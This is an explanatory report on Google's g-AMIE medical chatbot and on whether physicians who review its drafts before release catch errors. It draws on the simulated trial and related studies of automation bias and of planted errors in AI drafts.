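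In the later trial, it was hard to tell whether some remarks were medical advice. g-AMIE told one patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful, which could be a recommendation to monitor blood pressure or a request for more history. A nurse practitioner working under the same rule explained the term "complete mole", an abnormal pregnancy, to a patient who had read it in a pathology report. The explanation was textbook information, but the nurse practitioner added that someone should be monitoring the patient's hormone level. The raters did not class either remark as definite advice. A physician broke the rule more clearly by telling a pregnant patient taking epilepsy medicine that blood work was on order to adjust the dose, before the supervising physician had seen the case.

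Other developers set different limits on what an agent may tell patients. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for health agents that talk to patients, accepts guidance about a patient's own medicines if the agent presents it as education, with phrases such as "your provider may recommend", and tells the patient to confirm it. Google's definition depends on whether the recommendation is specific to the patient, so softer wording would probably not make such guidance acceptable. *CareGuardAI* (2026), a set of guardrails for similar systems, forbids diagnosing and prescribing, but its examples of safe replies include advice to seek medical attention if symptoms persist or worsen.

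This last difference matters for the woman who had vomited what looked like coffee grounds. g-AMIE responded that the vomiting could be a sign of something significant, recorded it and invited other questions. When she asked about tests and then about cancer, it replied that a doctor would review the conversation and that she would get instructions by email. It did not advise her to go to hospital if she vomited again, and the reviewing physician added that warning to the message afterwards. A real patient who may be bleeding should not have to wait for that warning until a physician reaches her case in the queue.

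A guardrail could include an exception for emergencies, but the model would then decide what counts as an emergency without a physician's approval. The AMIE version that Brodeur and colleagues tested in Boston could discuss possible conditions with patients directly, but a physician was reading the conversation as it happened.

### Writing the note

The SOAP format is part of the problem-oriented medical record, which the physician Larry Weed invented in the 1960s. The format gives clinicians a standard way to hand over a patient and lets others audit the care. It also suits review because it separates what the patient said from what the clinician concluded, so a reviewer can accept the history and still reject the diagnosis. g-AMIE's note agent keeps this separation and writes in three steps.

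| Step | The agent works from | It writes | Required form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The transcript | Subjective and objective parts | Fixed headings, with "N/A" where the transcript has no information |
| 2 | The transcript and the text from step 1 | Assessment and plan | Assessment: analysis, ranked diagnoses and a reason for each. Plan: a looser list of next steps |
| 3 | The transcript and the whole note | Message to the patient | None |

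The team had the model write the subjective and objective parts first because these are summaries, while the assessment and plan require clinical reasoning. Physicians told the team that they work the same way, gathering the facts before interpreting them. The order also guards against a known weakness of language models, which tend to lose facts from the middle of a long conversation. Having an organised summary beside the transcript should help the model use everything the patient said.

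The subjective part has headings for the main complaint, present illness, past illnesses, operations, medicines, allergies and social circumstances. The present illness has separate entries for onset, location, duration, character, what makes it better or worse, whether it spreads, timing and severity. The objective part lists vital signs, examination findings, laboratory tests and imaging, as far as the patient can report them.

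An "N/A" can alert the reviewer to a question that may need asking. But it looks the same whether the patient never gave the information or the model overlooked it, so the reviewer can only tell which by checking the transcript.

The team used constrained decoding to make the model keep to the headings. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) describes the general method. The software works out which tokens the required form allows at that point and rules out the others, so the model's next token must come from the rest. The software then updates its place in the form and repeats the process. If the next thing in the note must be the heading "Location", the model can't write anything else there.

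Tokens don't line up neatly with the parts of a form, since one token may contain both the end of an entry and the punctuation that begins the next. Koo and colleagues solve this problem by turning the form and the vocabulary into automata (maps of the permitted moves from one position to the next) and combining them into a single map that works token by token.

Constrained decoding guarantees the form of the note but not its content. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks. The models formatted their output correctly between 78.6% and 100% of the time without constraints, and 100% of the time with them. But when a task called for both a web search and an email, the smallest model produced only the search, with or without constraints, because the required format allowed only one action. Another model produced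 both, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Gemini 2.0 Flash is much more capable and should make such crude mistakes less often, but it can still put the wrong content under a correct heading in a SOAP note.

The message to the patient has no required format because the team wanted it to sound natural and kind. The model is told to explain the findings, the possible diagnoses and the next steps in plain language. The message includes the advice that the guardrail agent kept out of the chat, and the physician is the only remaining safeguard before the patient sees it.

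### The physician's screen

The researchers designed the cockpit with ten outpatient physicians, who had between six and more than thirty years of experience after residency. Each physician joined an hour-long video call, answered questions about how they use patient records, and then spent 20 minutes sketching the screen they would want. The researchers asked the physicians to think of the AI as a resident checking in by text before finishing a visit.

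All ten wanted the SOAP format, access to the full transcript, and the ability to edit every part of the note. They saw the transcript as the way to check the AI's reasoning, because they could see for themselves which symptoms the patient had reported or denied. According to Stutz and Harris, a designer then drafted the screen from these findings.

The reviewing physician can end a case only by sending the message or by asking the patient to return for another text consultation. The instructions for the sketching exercise described a third option, in which the physician would talk to the patient directly, but the finished screen did not include it. Physicians who used the screen in the trial wanted that option. In interviews, seven of them suggested ways to do more, including calling the patient back, scheduling tests, and arranging emergency care or an ambulance. They also wanted the screen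 to show the care setting, since a plan that suits an emergency department may be wrong for a primary care clinic.

With only two actions available, the physician has to handle very different problems in the same way. For the woman with possible bleeding, the physician could add a warning to the message but could not make sure she read it. If one fact is missing, the physician must either guess or send the patient back for another consultation, even though a one-minute phone call might supply it.

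Correcting the draft also takes more work than it may seem. The model writes the note and the message before the physician opens the case, so a physician who changes the diagnosis in the note has to change it in the message too. The interviewed physicians found editing mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and billing at once. They also complained that the subjective part was often one long paragraph, which makes it harder to compare with the transcript.

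### How one symptom disappeared

One of g-AMIE's errors in the trial illustrates these steps. The patient had pain in the upper right of the abdomen, but g-AMIE missed this symptom and therefore described cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues describe the case in one sentence and list it among the confabulations in the notes, which suggests that the patient had reported the pain but the note omitted it. The rest of this account is inferred from the system's design.

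The location of the pain matters here because an examination in cholecystitis usually finds tenderness in the upper right of the abdomen, according to Osmosis' *Cholecystitis*, a teaching resource for clinicians. In a text chat, the patient's description is the nearest substitute for an examination. The same resource recommends starting fluids, antibiotics and pain relief on suspicion, before diagnostic tests, so moving cholecystitis down the list could delay treatment.

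In the interview, the patient mentions the pain, and the dialogue agent adds it to its running summary or fails to. At the end, the patient reads a summary and can correct it. This check covers only the summary in the chat. The note agent later writes its own summary from the transcript, so the patient may have confirmed an accurate account that never reached the physician. The guardrail agent looks for medical advice in replies to the patient and does not check whether anything is accurate or complete.

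The error most likely entered when the note agent wrote the subjective part. The form requires an entry for location, but "abdomen" or "N/A" satisfies that requirement as well as "upper right abdomen" does, so constrained decoding would not reject the note.

The agent could have caught the omission when it wrote the assessment, because it received the full transcript again. But the team designed this step to reason from the organised summary rather than reinterpret the conversation. Although this normally makes the assessment more orderly, here it would have carried the omission forward, and the absence of pain from the summary became a reason to doubt the right condition. The message to the patient, written from the same note, would then have repeated the doubt in plainer words.

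The physician is the first person who could have caught the mistake before the patient received the plan. A careful reader would find the pain in the transcript. The note also gives a reason for ranking cholecystitis lower, which the physician can check against the conversation. Without that reason, the lower ranking would look like an ordinary clinical judgement. Physicians in the trial sometimes deleted these justifications to shorten the notes, which makes the notes quicker to read but removes evidence that a later clinician could use to spot the error. Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected confabulations, but they do not describe what the reviewer did in this case.

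Omissions like this are common in notes that AI writes. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products that write notes from primary care visits and found omissions in all of them. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a larger study by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences and found an omission rate of 3.45%, against 1.47% for confabulations. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave feedback on AI summaries of patient charts and also reported missing information more often than invented information. A physician may question an invented symptom because it appears in the note, but to notice a missing one, the physician has to read the transcript or think of the question independently.

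Software could make this easier. Koo and colleagues describe a constraint that forces a model to copy a passage exactly from a reference text, such as something the user said. A note agent could use it to quote the patient beside each symptom. The physician would know the quotations were real, but not whether the model had chosen the right ones.

A second model could also compare the note with the transcript before the physician sees it. Google's team already had an automated rater that checked whether the note's subjective and objective parts captured all the critical information in the conversation. They used it to evaluate finished notes, not to flag problems for the reviewing physician. Running it before the physician's review might have shown that the note left out the pain, although the rater used the same model as the note agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and could easily have overlooked the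 same things.

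## What did the controlled test of review before release find?

The missing abdominal pain was one error in a trial of 180 simulated consultations. Vedadi and colleagues ran the trial to see whether a physician can safely take over where g-AMIE stops. On most measures, g-AMIE's drafts were better than those of the human clinicians in the same trial. The experienced physicians who reviewed the drafts approved nearly all of them and edited many, but on average their edits did not improve the diagnoses.

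### How the trial worked

The team used Gemini to sort the conditions from AMIE's first trial against British guidance on what a physician assistant should be able to diagnose or manage alone, then chose 30 that met this standard and 30 that did not. They favoured harder conditions so that the reviewers would have something to do. An OSCE laboratory wrote a script for each case, with an answer key giving the diagnosis, the recommended next steps and ten "red flag" questions about symptoms that could point to something serious.

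The same actor played each patient in three text-chat consultations, one with g-AMIE, one with a primary care physician, and one with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The 20 US physicians were early in their careers, with a median of 4.5 years in practice. The ten nurse practitioners had a median of eight years and the ten physician assistants a median of six. g-AMIE and the clinicians all worked under the rule against individualized medical advice, but the actors' scripts had the patients ask about diagnoses. The clinicians then wrote their own SOAP notes and patient messages in an online form, with the transcript open beside it.

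Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years in practice and experience supervising others, reviewed all the drafts on Google's screen. They did not know who had conducted the interview, and they were told to act as if they would be responsible for the patient's outcome. Then 19 independent primary care physicians used the answer key to score the transcripts, the drafts before and after editing, and the reviewers' decisions. According to Stutz and Harris, only one rater scored each case, so the scores depend a good deal on individual taste.

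The blinding may also have been imperfect, because g-AMIE's notes were considerably longer than the clinicians', and a reviewer who had seen a few of each could probably guess which were which.

### What the reviewing physicians received

| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individualized medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
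| Red-flag questions covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Confabulation rate | 12.5% | 21% | 14.3% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Recommended next steps included in the plan | 38.5% | 32.9% | 34.1% |

The raters found no g-AMIE consultation that definitely contained medical advice, compared with 15% of the early-career physicians' consultations and 5% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants'. Some of the physicians gave advice up to four times in one conversation. This is unsurprising, because physicians are used to telling patients what they think, and nobody had trained this group to hold back.

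g-AMIE missed about a third of the red-flag questions. Vedadi and colleagues point out that a good clinician would not ask all ten, since the laboratory made the lists deliberately broad, so the figures are better for comparing the groups than for judging whether an interview was safe. A human interviewer could still do better in a particular case. g-AMIE never asked about the coffee-ground vomit, but the nurse practitioner or assistant who interviewed the same character asked directly about blood in her stool or vomit. The patient then mentioned black, tarry stools as well, which are another sign of bleeding. The clinician also asked for her temperature, pulse and blood pressure, which the actors could report if asked. g-AMIE often left the objective part of the note empty, and this was the one part where both human groups scored higher.

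The accuracy figures may be biased towards g-AMIE, because the automated rater that checked the first diagnosis against the answer key ran on the same model and could have been more lenient towards wording like its own. However, the independent physicians rated g-AMIE's differential diagnoses as more appropriate than those of either human group, so the ranking is probably right, though the size of the gap is less certain.

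The management plans were weak in every group. By the automated rater's count, no group's plans included even 40% of the recommended steps. The physician raters often found tests and treatments missing. They also found several cases in which the draft did not recommend a video or in-person assessment that the patient needed, and few in which a draft recommended one unnecessarily. An experienced physician should be well placed to fill gaps like these.

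The early-career physicians were usually more confident in their assessments and plans than the nurse practitioners and assistants, but the raters did not find their work more complete. A physician reviewing these notes could not have relied on the writer's confidence to locate problems.

### What the reviewers did

The reviewing physicians released g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases (56 of 60) and asked for another consultation in the other four. They released 80% of the early-career physicians' messages. They released the nurse practitioners' and assistants' messages as often as g-AMIE's, although the raters scored g-AMIE's drafts higher on most measures.

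The reviewers often made changes before approving. In 55% of cases, they saw no clinically significant reason to edit g-AMIE's message, and in the rest they saw one or were unsure. They changed the plan most often. They thought half of g-AMIE's plans needed a clinically significant edit, compared with 60% of plans by early-career physicians and 58.3% of plans by nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

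Vedadi and colleagues found that the reviewers consistently corrected confabulations in the drafts. The reviewers also added missing tests and advice to seek more urgent care, about as often for g-AMIE as for the human groups. However, the reviewer who added the hospital warning for the woman with possible bleeding did not add the name or dose of the acid-reducing drug, which the plans from both human groups included after review.

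Many of the other edits to g-AMIE's drafts only made them shorter.

#### Review time

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took slightly longer than reviewing a case from either human group, but only about 60% as long as a full text consultation by a physician, which Google presents as a 40% time saving. The consultation time comes from AMIE's first trial, which used different physicians, so some of the difference could be due to the physicians or the cases. Physicians in text consultations also spend time waiting for patients to type, so the saving might be smaller compared with a spoken visit, which the researchers did not test.

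The 60% figure also leaves out the second consultation for the four patients whom the reviewers asked back. The physicians reviewed one case at a time in a study. In a clinic, the saving would depend on whether they still read the transcripts as carefully at the end of a long queue.

In a smaller study, *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports about patients with chronic diseases. They rated the drafts 4.86 on a scale where 5 meant equal to their own usual standard. But they did not feel that the drafts saved them significant time, because they were accountable for the reports and still had to check everything. This study asked physicians for their impressions, while Google's team timed them, so both results can be true. Together, they suggest that a good draft saves little time if the physician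 checks it thoroughly.

### What the edits did to the drafts

The reviewers' edits raised the diagnostic quality rating of g-AMIE's draft in four of 60 cases, lowered it in 13 (21.7%) and left it the same in 43. Editing improved the early-career physicians' drafts in 12 cases and the nurse practitioners' and assistants' drafts in ten. On average, editing tended to help both human groups, whereas g-AMIE's differential diagnoses became less appropriate.

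The 93.3% covers every case, including those where the reviewer had no reason to change the diagnosis and those where the draft already had the top rating, so it does not mean that 93.3% of edits were useless. The split between the 13 and the four is more informative, because if edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in twenty. That is suggestive, but it depends on single ratings. Vedadi and colleagues report only that editing brought no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or management plans.

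A lower rating also may not mean that the reviewer replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. The raters compared the whole list of conditions with the answer key, so a reviewer could lower the score by deleting a plausible alternative to keep the note short, even if the first diagnosis stayed the same.

Editing had more mixed effects on the management plans. It tended to worsen the choice of tests, one of g-AMIE's strengths, and to improve the follow-up recommendations, where the nurse practitioners and assistants had done better than g-AMIE.

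The raters also judged each reviewer's decision about the patient message. For g-AMIE's cases, they judged the decision appropriate half the time. In 6.7% of cases they thought the reviewer should have asked the patient for more information instead, and in the remaining 43.3% they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately. That last category covered both messages that should have been sent unchanged and messages that needed more changes.

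#### A rough catch rate

One rating scale gives an estimate of how often the reviewers caught serious errors. The raters scored each case as a whole, from the interview to the final decision. "Fair" meant that the case had a clinically significant error, which the reviewer corrected. "Poor" meant that it had such an error and the reviewer left it in or made the wrong decision.

For g-AMIE, 68.3% of cases scored well, which presumably means "good" or "excellent", and 20% scored "poor" or worse. The remaining 11.7%, or seven cases, were "fair". The reviewer therefore corrected seven of the 19 cases with a clinically significant error. By the same calculation, the reviewer corrected 18 of 39 such cases from the early-career physicians and 19 of 34 from the nurse practitioners and assistants.

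These numbers are rough. Some of the errors may have been in the interview, and a reviewer could not fix those by editing. The raters also can't have followed the scale exactly. A score of "fair" or above requires that the reviewer decided correctly. The raters scored 80% of g-AMIE's cases that high, but the same raters called only half of the decisions appropriate.

Even so, the estimate is hard to reconcile with the idea that an experienced physician will catch the errors that matter. g-AMIE's cases contained fewer serious errors than the human ones, and the reviewers corrected a smaller share of those errors. Review fell short as an error filter in this trial for both wrong and sound drafts.

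### Why the edits may not have helped

Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations, but most would apply equally to all three groups. These may explain why review was disappointing overall. They don't explain why it tended to help the human drafts but not g-AMIE's.

Lack of training is one of these. The reviewers received general instructions but no practice in using the screen or deciding when to edit. The researchers think more familiarity with AI would improve the results, so they treat them as a lower bound. That is possible, but the trial did not test it, and the same untrained reviewers improved a fair number of the human drafts.

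The screen gave reviewers only two options, regardless of who had written the draft. They might have decided differently with more options, which could explain part of the 43.3%, especially for patients who needed urgent care.

#### Different ideas of a good edit

The reviewers and the raters may also have had different goals. The reviewers had no care setting to go by and were writing partly for billing and for other clinicians, while the raters had an answer key.

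*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. In the study, nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited a language model's drafts for others, and told the model what to change for the rest. The drafts were generally accurate, and much of the editing adapted them to local practice and local patients' expectations. A rater who checks a note against a general answer key would give no credit for such edits and might mark them down.

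Google's team adds that the scoring method itself may be unreliable. Physicians developed most scales for rating clinical notes with notes written by people in mind, and agreement between raters fell sharply when other researchers used one of these scales on emergency room notes written with the help of scribes. If raters disagree about what makes a good note, small changes in quality after editing will be hard to detect in 60 cases.

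None of this fully accounts for the difference between the groups, because the raters and reviewers had the same mismatch in all three.

#### Regression to the mean

Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the pattern "could be a form of regression towards the mean". Extreme scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones because they are partly luck. If a rater happened to be generous to a g-AMIE draft, the next score would probably be lower even if the physician had changed nothing. Ratings also have a ceiling, so a draft with the top score can only stay there or fall.

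Luck and the ceiling could explain some of the 13 lowered ratings. Luck is a weaker explanation for the group averages, because they include all 60 drafts in each group, not just those with extreme scores.

The phrase fits better in a looser sense. If physicians edit each draft towards what they would have written themselves, drafts below their standard improve and drafts above it get worse. That would be a real effect of review, and it would also occur in a clinic. Researchers could separate this effect from changes in the ratings that happen without any editing by having raters score some unedited drafts twice.

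#### Long notes and mental load

The groups' notes did differ in length. g-AMIE's took longer to read, and reviewers used more of their edits to make them concise. Reviewers have less attention for checking the history against the transcript when they are also trimming paragraphs.

The seven reviewers who gave interviews also completed a version of the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task feels. They scored three tasks from memory: reading the transcript, editing the draft, and deciding what to send. The researchers suspect that g-AMIE's longer notes made editing more demanding, but they did not measure mental load separately for each group.

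There is little evidence that the length of the notes did harm. The team found no statistically significant correlation between note length and the raters' scores, though they could not rule out an effect on editing. The reviewers also rated the experience of overseeing g-AMIE as fair or better in 80% of cases, compared with 65% for the early-career physicians and 75% for the nurse practitioners and assistants. The difference between 80% and 75% was not significant. If long notes were the main problem, the reviewers would probably have liked them less.

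#### Fewer errors to correct

The simplest explanation is that g-AMIE's diagnoses were already better than those of the comparison group, so reviewers had fewer errors to correct and more good diagnoses they could make worse. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports on a 2026 *JAMA* essay arguing that this generally happens once a model outperforms physicians, though two of the essay's four writers have business interests in AI.

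In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians looked at AI recommendations, and their adherence to clinical guidelines rose to 70.0%. They made very few harmful changes. One physician rejected a suggestion to start levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, before a test had confirmed the diagnosis, and others accepted suggestions for sensible tests and safety checks.

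The results may differ because the physicians were editing different things. g-AMIE's reviewers started from a finished draft and could improve it only by finding something wrong or missing. The other physicians improved mainly by adding the model's suggestions, particularly in hospital and specialist cases outside their usual work.

### Limits of the trial

The task was unfamiliar to the human groups. Medical schools often teach students to link each question to a possible diagnosis, but the early-career physicians had to take a history while keeping their diagnosis to themselves. Vedadi and colleagues think this may have disturbed the physicians' reasoning, and say the trial probably underestimates what clinicians can do. The nurse practitioners and assistants may have done better because they had more experience, or because nursing education puts more weight on the patient's own account.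 Stutz and Harris warn against concluding that g-AMIE is superior to clinicians. The comparison of edits calls for the same caution, since clinicians used to the format would probably have written better drafts and left the reviewers less to improve.

Text chat probably favoured the model too. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) tested Google's later system, AI co-clinician, in 120 simulated telehealth visits where both the system and primary care physicians could see and hear the patient. The physicians equalled or outperformed it in every area, scoring 84% against its 73% for differential diagnosis and 90% against its 82% for management plans. The uncertainty ranges for these scores overlap, and Google has continued to develop its systems. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) describes a larger trial, with 100 scenarios,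 that compares AMIE by text and by video with physicians on video. Both studies score the consultation itself, so they help show how good the drafts might be in other formats, but they don't measure what a reviewing physician adds.

Using actors as patients limits what the test shows about the reviewers as well as the interviewers. A scripted actor describes the illness consistently and has no reason to hide anything, whereas real patients forget medicines, contradict themselves and sometimes write back the next day with something new. Physicians might be more useful as reviewers of such messy histories, or they might find the errors even harder to see. The reviewers also had instructions to behave as if they were responsible, but they faced no real consequences, such as being sued.

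Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the trial, built the system, chose the cases and adapted the rating scales. The paper's statement of interests describes every author as an Alphabet employee, although the paper lists one of them, Adam Rodman, at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess. Alphabet's involvement is a reason for caution about the results that favour g-AMIE. It is less of a concern for the finding that review did not reliably help, because that finding counts against the safeguard the company proposes.

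As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a repeat of the trial. The Boston study is the nearest follow-up with real patients, but it did not test review before release. The evidence on whether physicians improve a diagnostic chatbot's drafts before release therefore comes largely from 60 scripted cases, which used an older model and had one rater each.

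## Do physicians catch the model's errors?

By a rough count, the reviewing physicians in Google's trial corrected seven of the 19 g-AMIE cases that contained a serious error. Other researchers have measured error-catching more directly, either by planting mistakes in a model's output or by having physicians search patient records for bad advice and check how the clinician responded. In most of these tests, clinicians let more errors through than they stopped. None of the tests used a chatbot's interview with a patient, so they show how clinicians handle a model's wrong answers but show less about how they handle questions the model failed to ask.

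### Planted errors in diagnostic suggestions

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to judge their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual resources. Half received the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

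Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps. Scores averaged 84.9% with error-free suggestions and 73.3% with flawed ones, a gap of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free suggestions and 76.1% with flawed ones.

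These averages probably understate the effect of an error, because only half of the second group's cases contained one. If the errors did not affect performance on the three error-free cases, physicians given a flawed suggestion still chose the right diagnosis roughly 54% to 62% of the time, depending on whether one uses the adjusted or the raw difference. Some of them may never have seen the error, since only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

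The trial does not show whether flawed advice made the physicians perform worse than they would have alone, because every group had access to ChatGPT. The comparison group had good advice on every case, which probably raised its scores. The trial also does not show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it.

#### Wrong information or a wrong machine

Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu reply that the trial shows the effect of wrong information rather than of machines. A wrong diagnosis handed over by a colleague can also mislead a physician, and the trial had no group that received the same errors from a person.

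An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying only the stated source of the advice. Physicians would diagnose the same cases with the same advice, but some would be told it came from a language model and others that it came from a senior colleague or a reference book. Some of the advice would be right and some wrong, because a physician who trusts a source more should gain more from its good advice and lose more from its bad advice. Comparing these physicians with a group given no advice would show how far the errors pulled them below their own level. If wrong advice lowered scores equally under every label, the problem would be wrong information. A larger drop under the AI label would be evidence of automation bias in the strict sense. Detecting a difference between labels would take many more than 44 physicians, since it is likely to be smaller than the effect of the errors.

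Google's trial offers some indirect support for the reply. Its reviewers left many serious errors uncorrected in both the human clinicians' cases and g-AMIE's. They were not told who had written each draft, so trust in machines cannot easily explain the uncorrected errors.

The reason a physician accepted the model's mistake matters to a clinic choosing its safeguards. A course on the weaknesses of language models should help if physicians trust machines too much, but it would help less if they are slow to question any text that looks competent.

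### Planted errors in messages to patients

Qazi's physicians wrote their own answers, whereas a physician reviewing a model's output before release decides whether to send text that already exists. Biro and colleagues tested that decision in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They showed 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send.

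Four of the drafts contained errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood that can begin with vomiting, for a stomach bug.

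In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of two thirds of the flawed drafts each. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them, and only one physician fixed all four drafts. Only five noticed what the draft had left out in the child's case, which should have been the most alarming.

Between 35% and 45% of physicians sent each flawed draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. A clinic that treats edits as a sign of careful review would have counted those messages as checked.

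In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% thought they were safe to use. Probably no one had told the physicians how they had performed, so these ratings mostly show how the drafts felt to work with. A clinic that surveyed its reviewers about safety would probably get a similarly reassuring answer.

Biro and colleagues' simulation had no group that answered the same messages from scratch, so it shows that review let errors through but not how many of them the physicians would have made themselves. A physician who did not know that the vaccination advice had changed, for example, would have given the old advice anyway. The sample was also small, and the patients were invented. However, the task closely resembles the one on Google's screen.

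### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

Evidence from real care comes from Penda Health, a private social enterprise that runs 16 urgent and primary care clinics in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu county. In early 2024 it added a button to its records system that sends the clinician's notes, without the patient's identity, to GPT-4o, which returns comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had Kenyan physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which staff had used the tool.

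Most of the staff were not physicians but clinical officers, who train for a three-year diploma and are licensed to diagnose and prescribe on their own. They wrote their own notes before asking for the model's opinion, whereas a physician reviewing a chatbot's draft starts with the model's output.

The reviewers found a harmful recommendation in 115 of the model's replies (7.8%), most often an inappropriate medicine. Clinicians adopted 25 of these in full and 42 in part, so 67 reached the final documentation. They did not act on the other 48. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

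The tool also removed risks. The clinicians' own first notes raised a safety concern in 547 of the visits, far more often than the model's replies did. After reading the model's advice, clinicians fully removed the risk in 67 notes and partly removed it in 51. (The paper's abstract describes all 118 as fully removed, but its results give this split.)

#### Doing nothing

Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice and only 22% of the beneficial advice. At least part of this gap may come from inaction rather than a preference for bad advice, since clinicians changed nothing after reading the model's reply in 62% of the visits. Leaving the note unchanged meant ignoring any good advice that called for a change. It also kept any mistake already in the note that the model had endorsed, and that mistake could then look like adopted advice.

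The team's own audit supports this reading. It found that many of the replies reviewers had marked as major safety concerns were matters of judgement. Most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down, and few were new harmful suggestions. One reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns. So the 58% probably overstates how often the model led a clinician into an error, though it still counts mistakes that a second opinion should have caught and did not.

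The same team then ran a randomised trial in these clinics (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a newer version of the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The new version ran automatically as clinicians wrote their notes and showed a red alert when the model classified something in them as wrong or harmful. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it, a difference that was not significant.

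An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated the model's advice as definitely or mostly safe in 918 of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases. Because the panel rated just 42 pieces of advice unsafe and 40 neutral, at least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses were to safe advice, and presumably most of these were failures to follow it.

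These clinicians did not defer to the model too readily and, if anything, were reluctant to change their decisions, whether the model was right or wrong. But a clinician who resists changing a note because it already exists might resist changing a model's draft for the same reason. In that case, the habit that protected patients from some of the model's bad advice in Kenya would let its errors through in a system like Google's, where the model writes the first draft.

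### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Developers often attach sources to a model's answers so that clinicians can check them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested what physicians do with such sources. The study's system, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks, answers a question and cites the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries who treat skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they chose an answer alone, saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their choice.

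Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 decisions, 110 went from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong, which are called harmful reversals. CORA contradicted a physician's correct answer in 48 decisions, and the physician abandoned that answer in 17 of them. The other six harmful reversals must have come in questions where CORA had agreed with the physician.

The 48 decisions are the most relevant to oversight because in each one the physician had the right answer and the model gave a wrong one. Physicians kept the right answer in 31 (64.6%). They did so in 23 of the 25 decisions (92%) where they judged that none of the passages supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 (34.8%) where at least one passage seemed to support it.

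#### Whether the citation caused the change

These percentages are imprecise because they come from few decisions. The confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17.2% to 52.6%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between the two groups, but the cause is less clear. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and a physician who was already wavering may have read an ambiguous passage more generously. The questions with convincing passages may also have been the ones where CORA's wrong answer was most tempting. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the citations experimentally, and they propose pairing correct and incorrect answers with passages that support the answer, merely match its topic, or contradict it, or with no passage at all.

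Physicians had good reason to rely on supporting passages. CORA was correct in 92.9% of questions where most of the raters found a supporting passage, and in 65.8% where they did not. Good passages also helped physicians correct their own errors. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched in 76.9% of decisions with apparent support and 34% without it. A physician who trusts a supported answer will usually be right, and the harm falls on the few patients for whom a convincing passage accompanies a wrong answer.

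A source can discuss the right disease and drug but lack the fact needed to answer the question. Chanda and colleagues think such a source may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verifiable. The justifications in g-AMIE's notes may have a similar effect, because a physician who reads only the note may take a stated reason as proof that somebody has already checked it.

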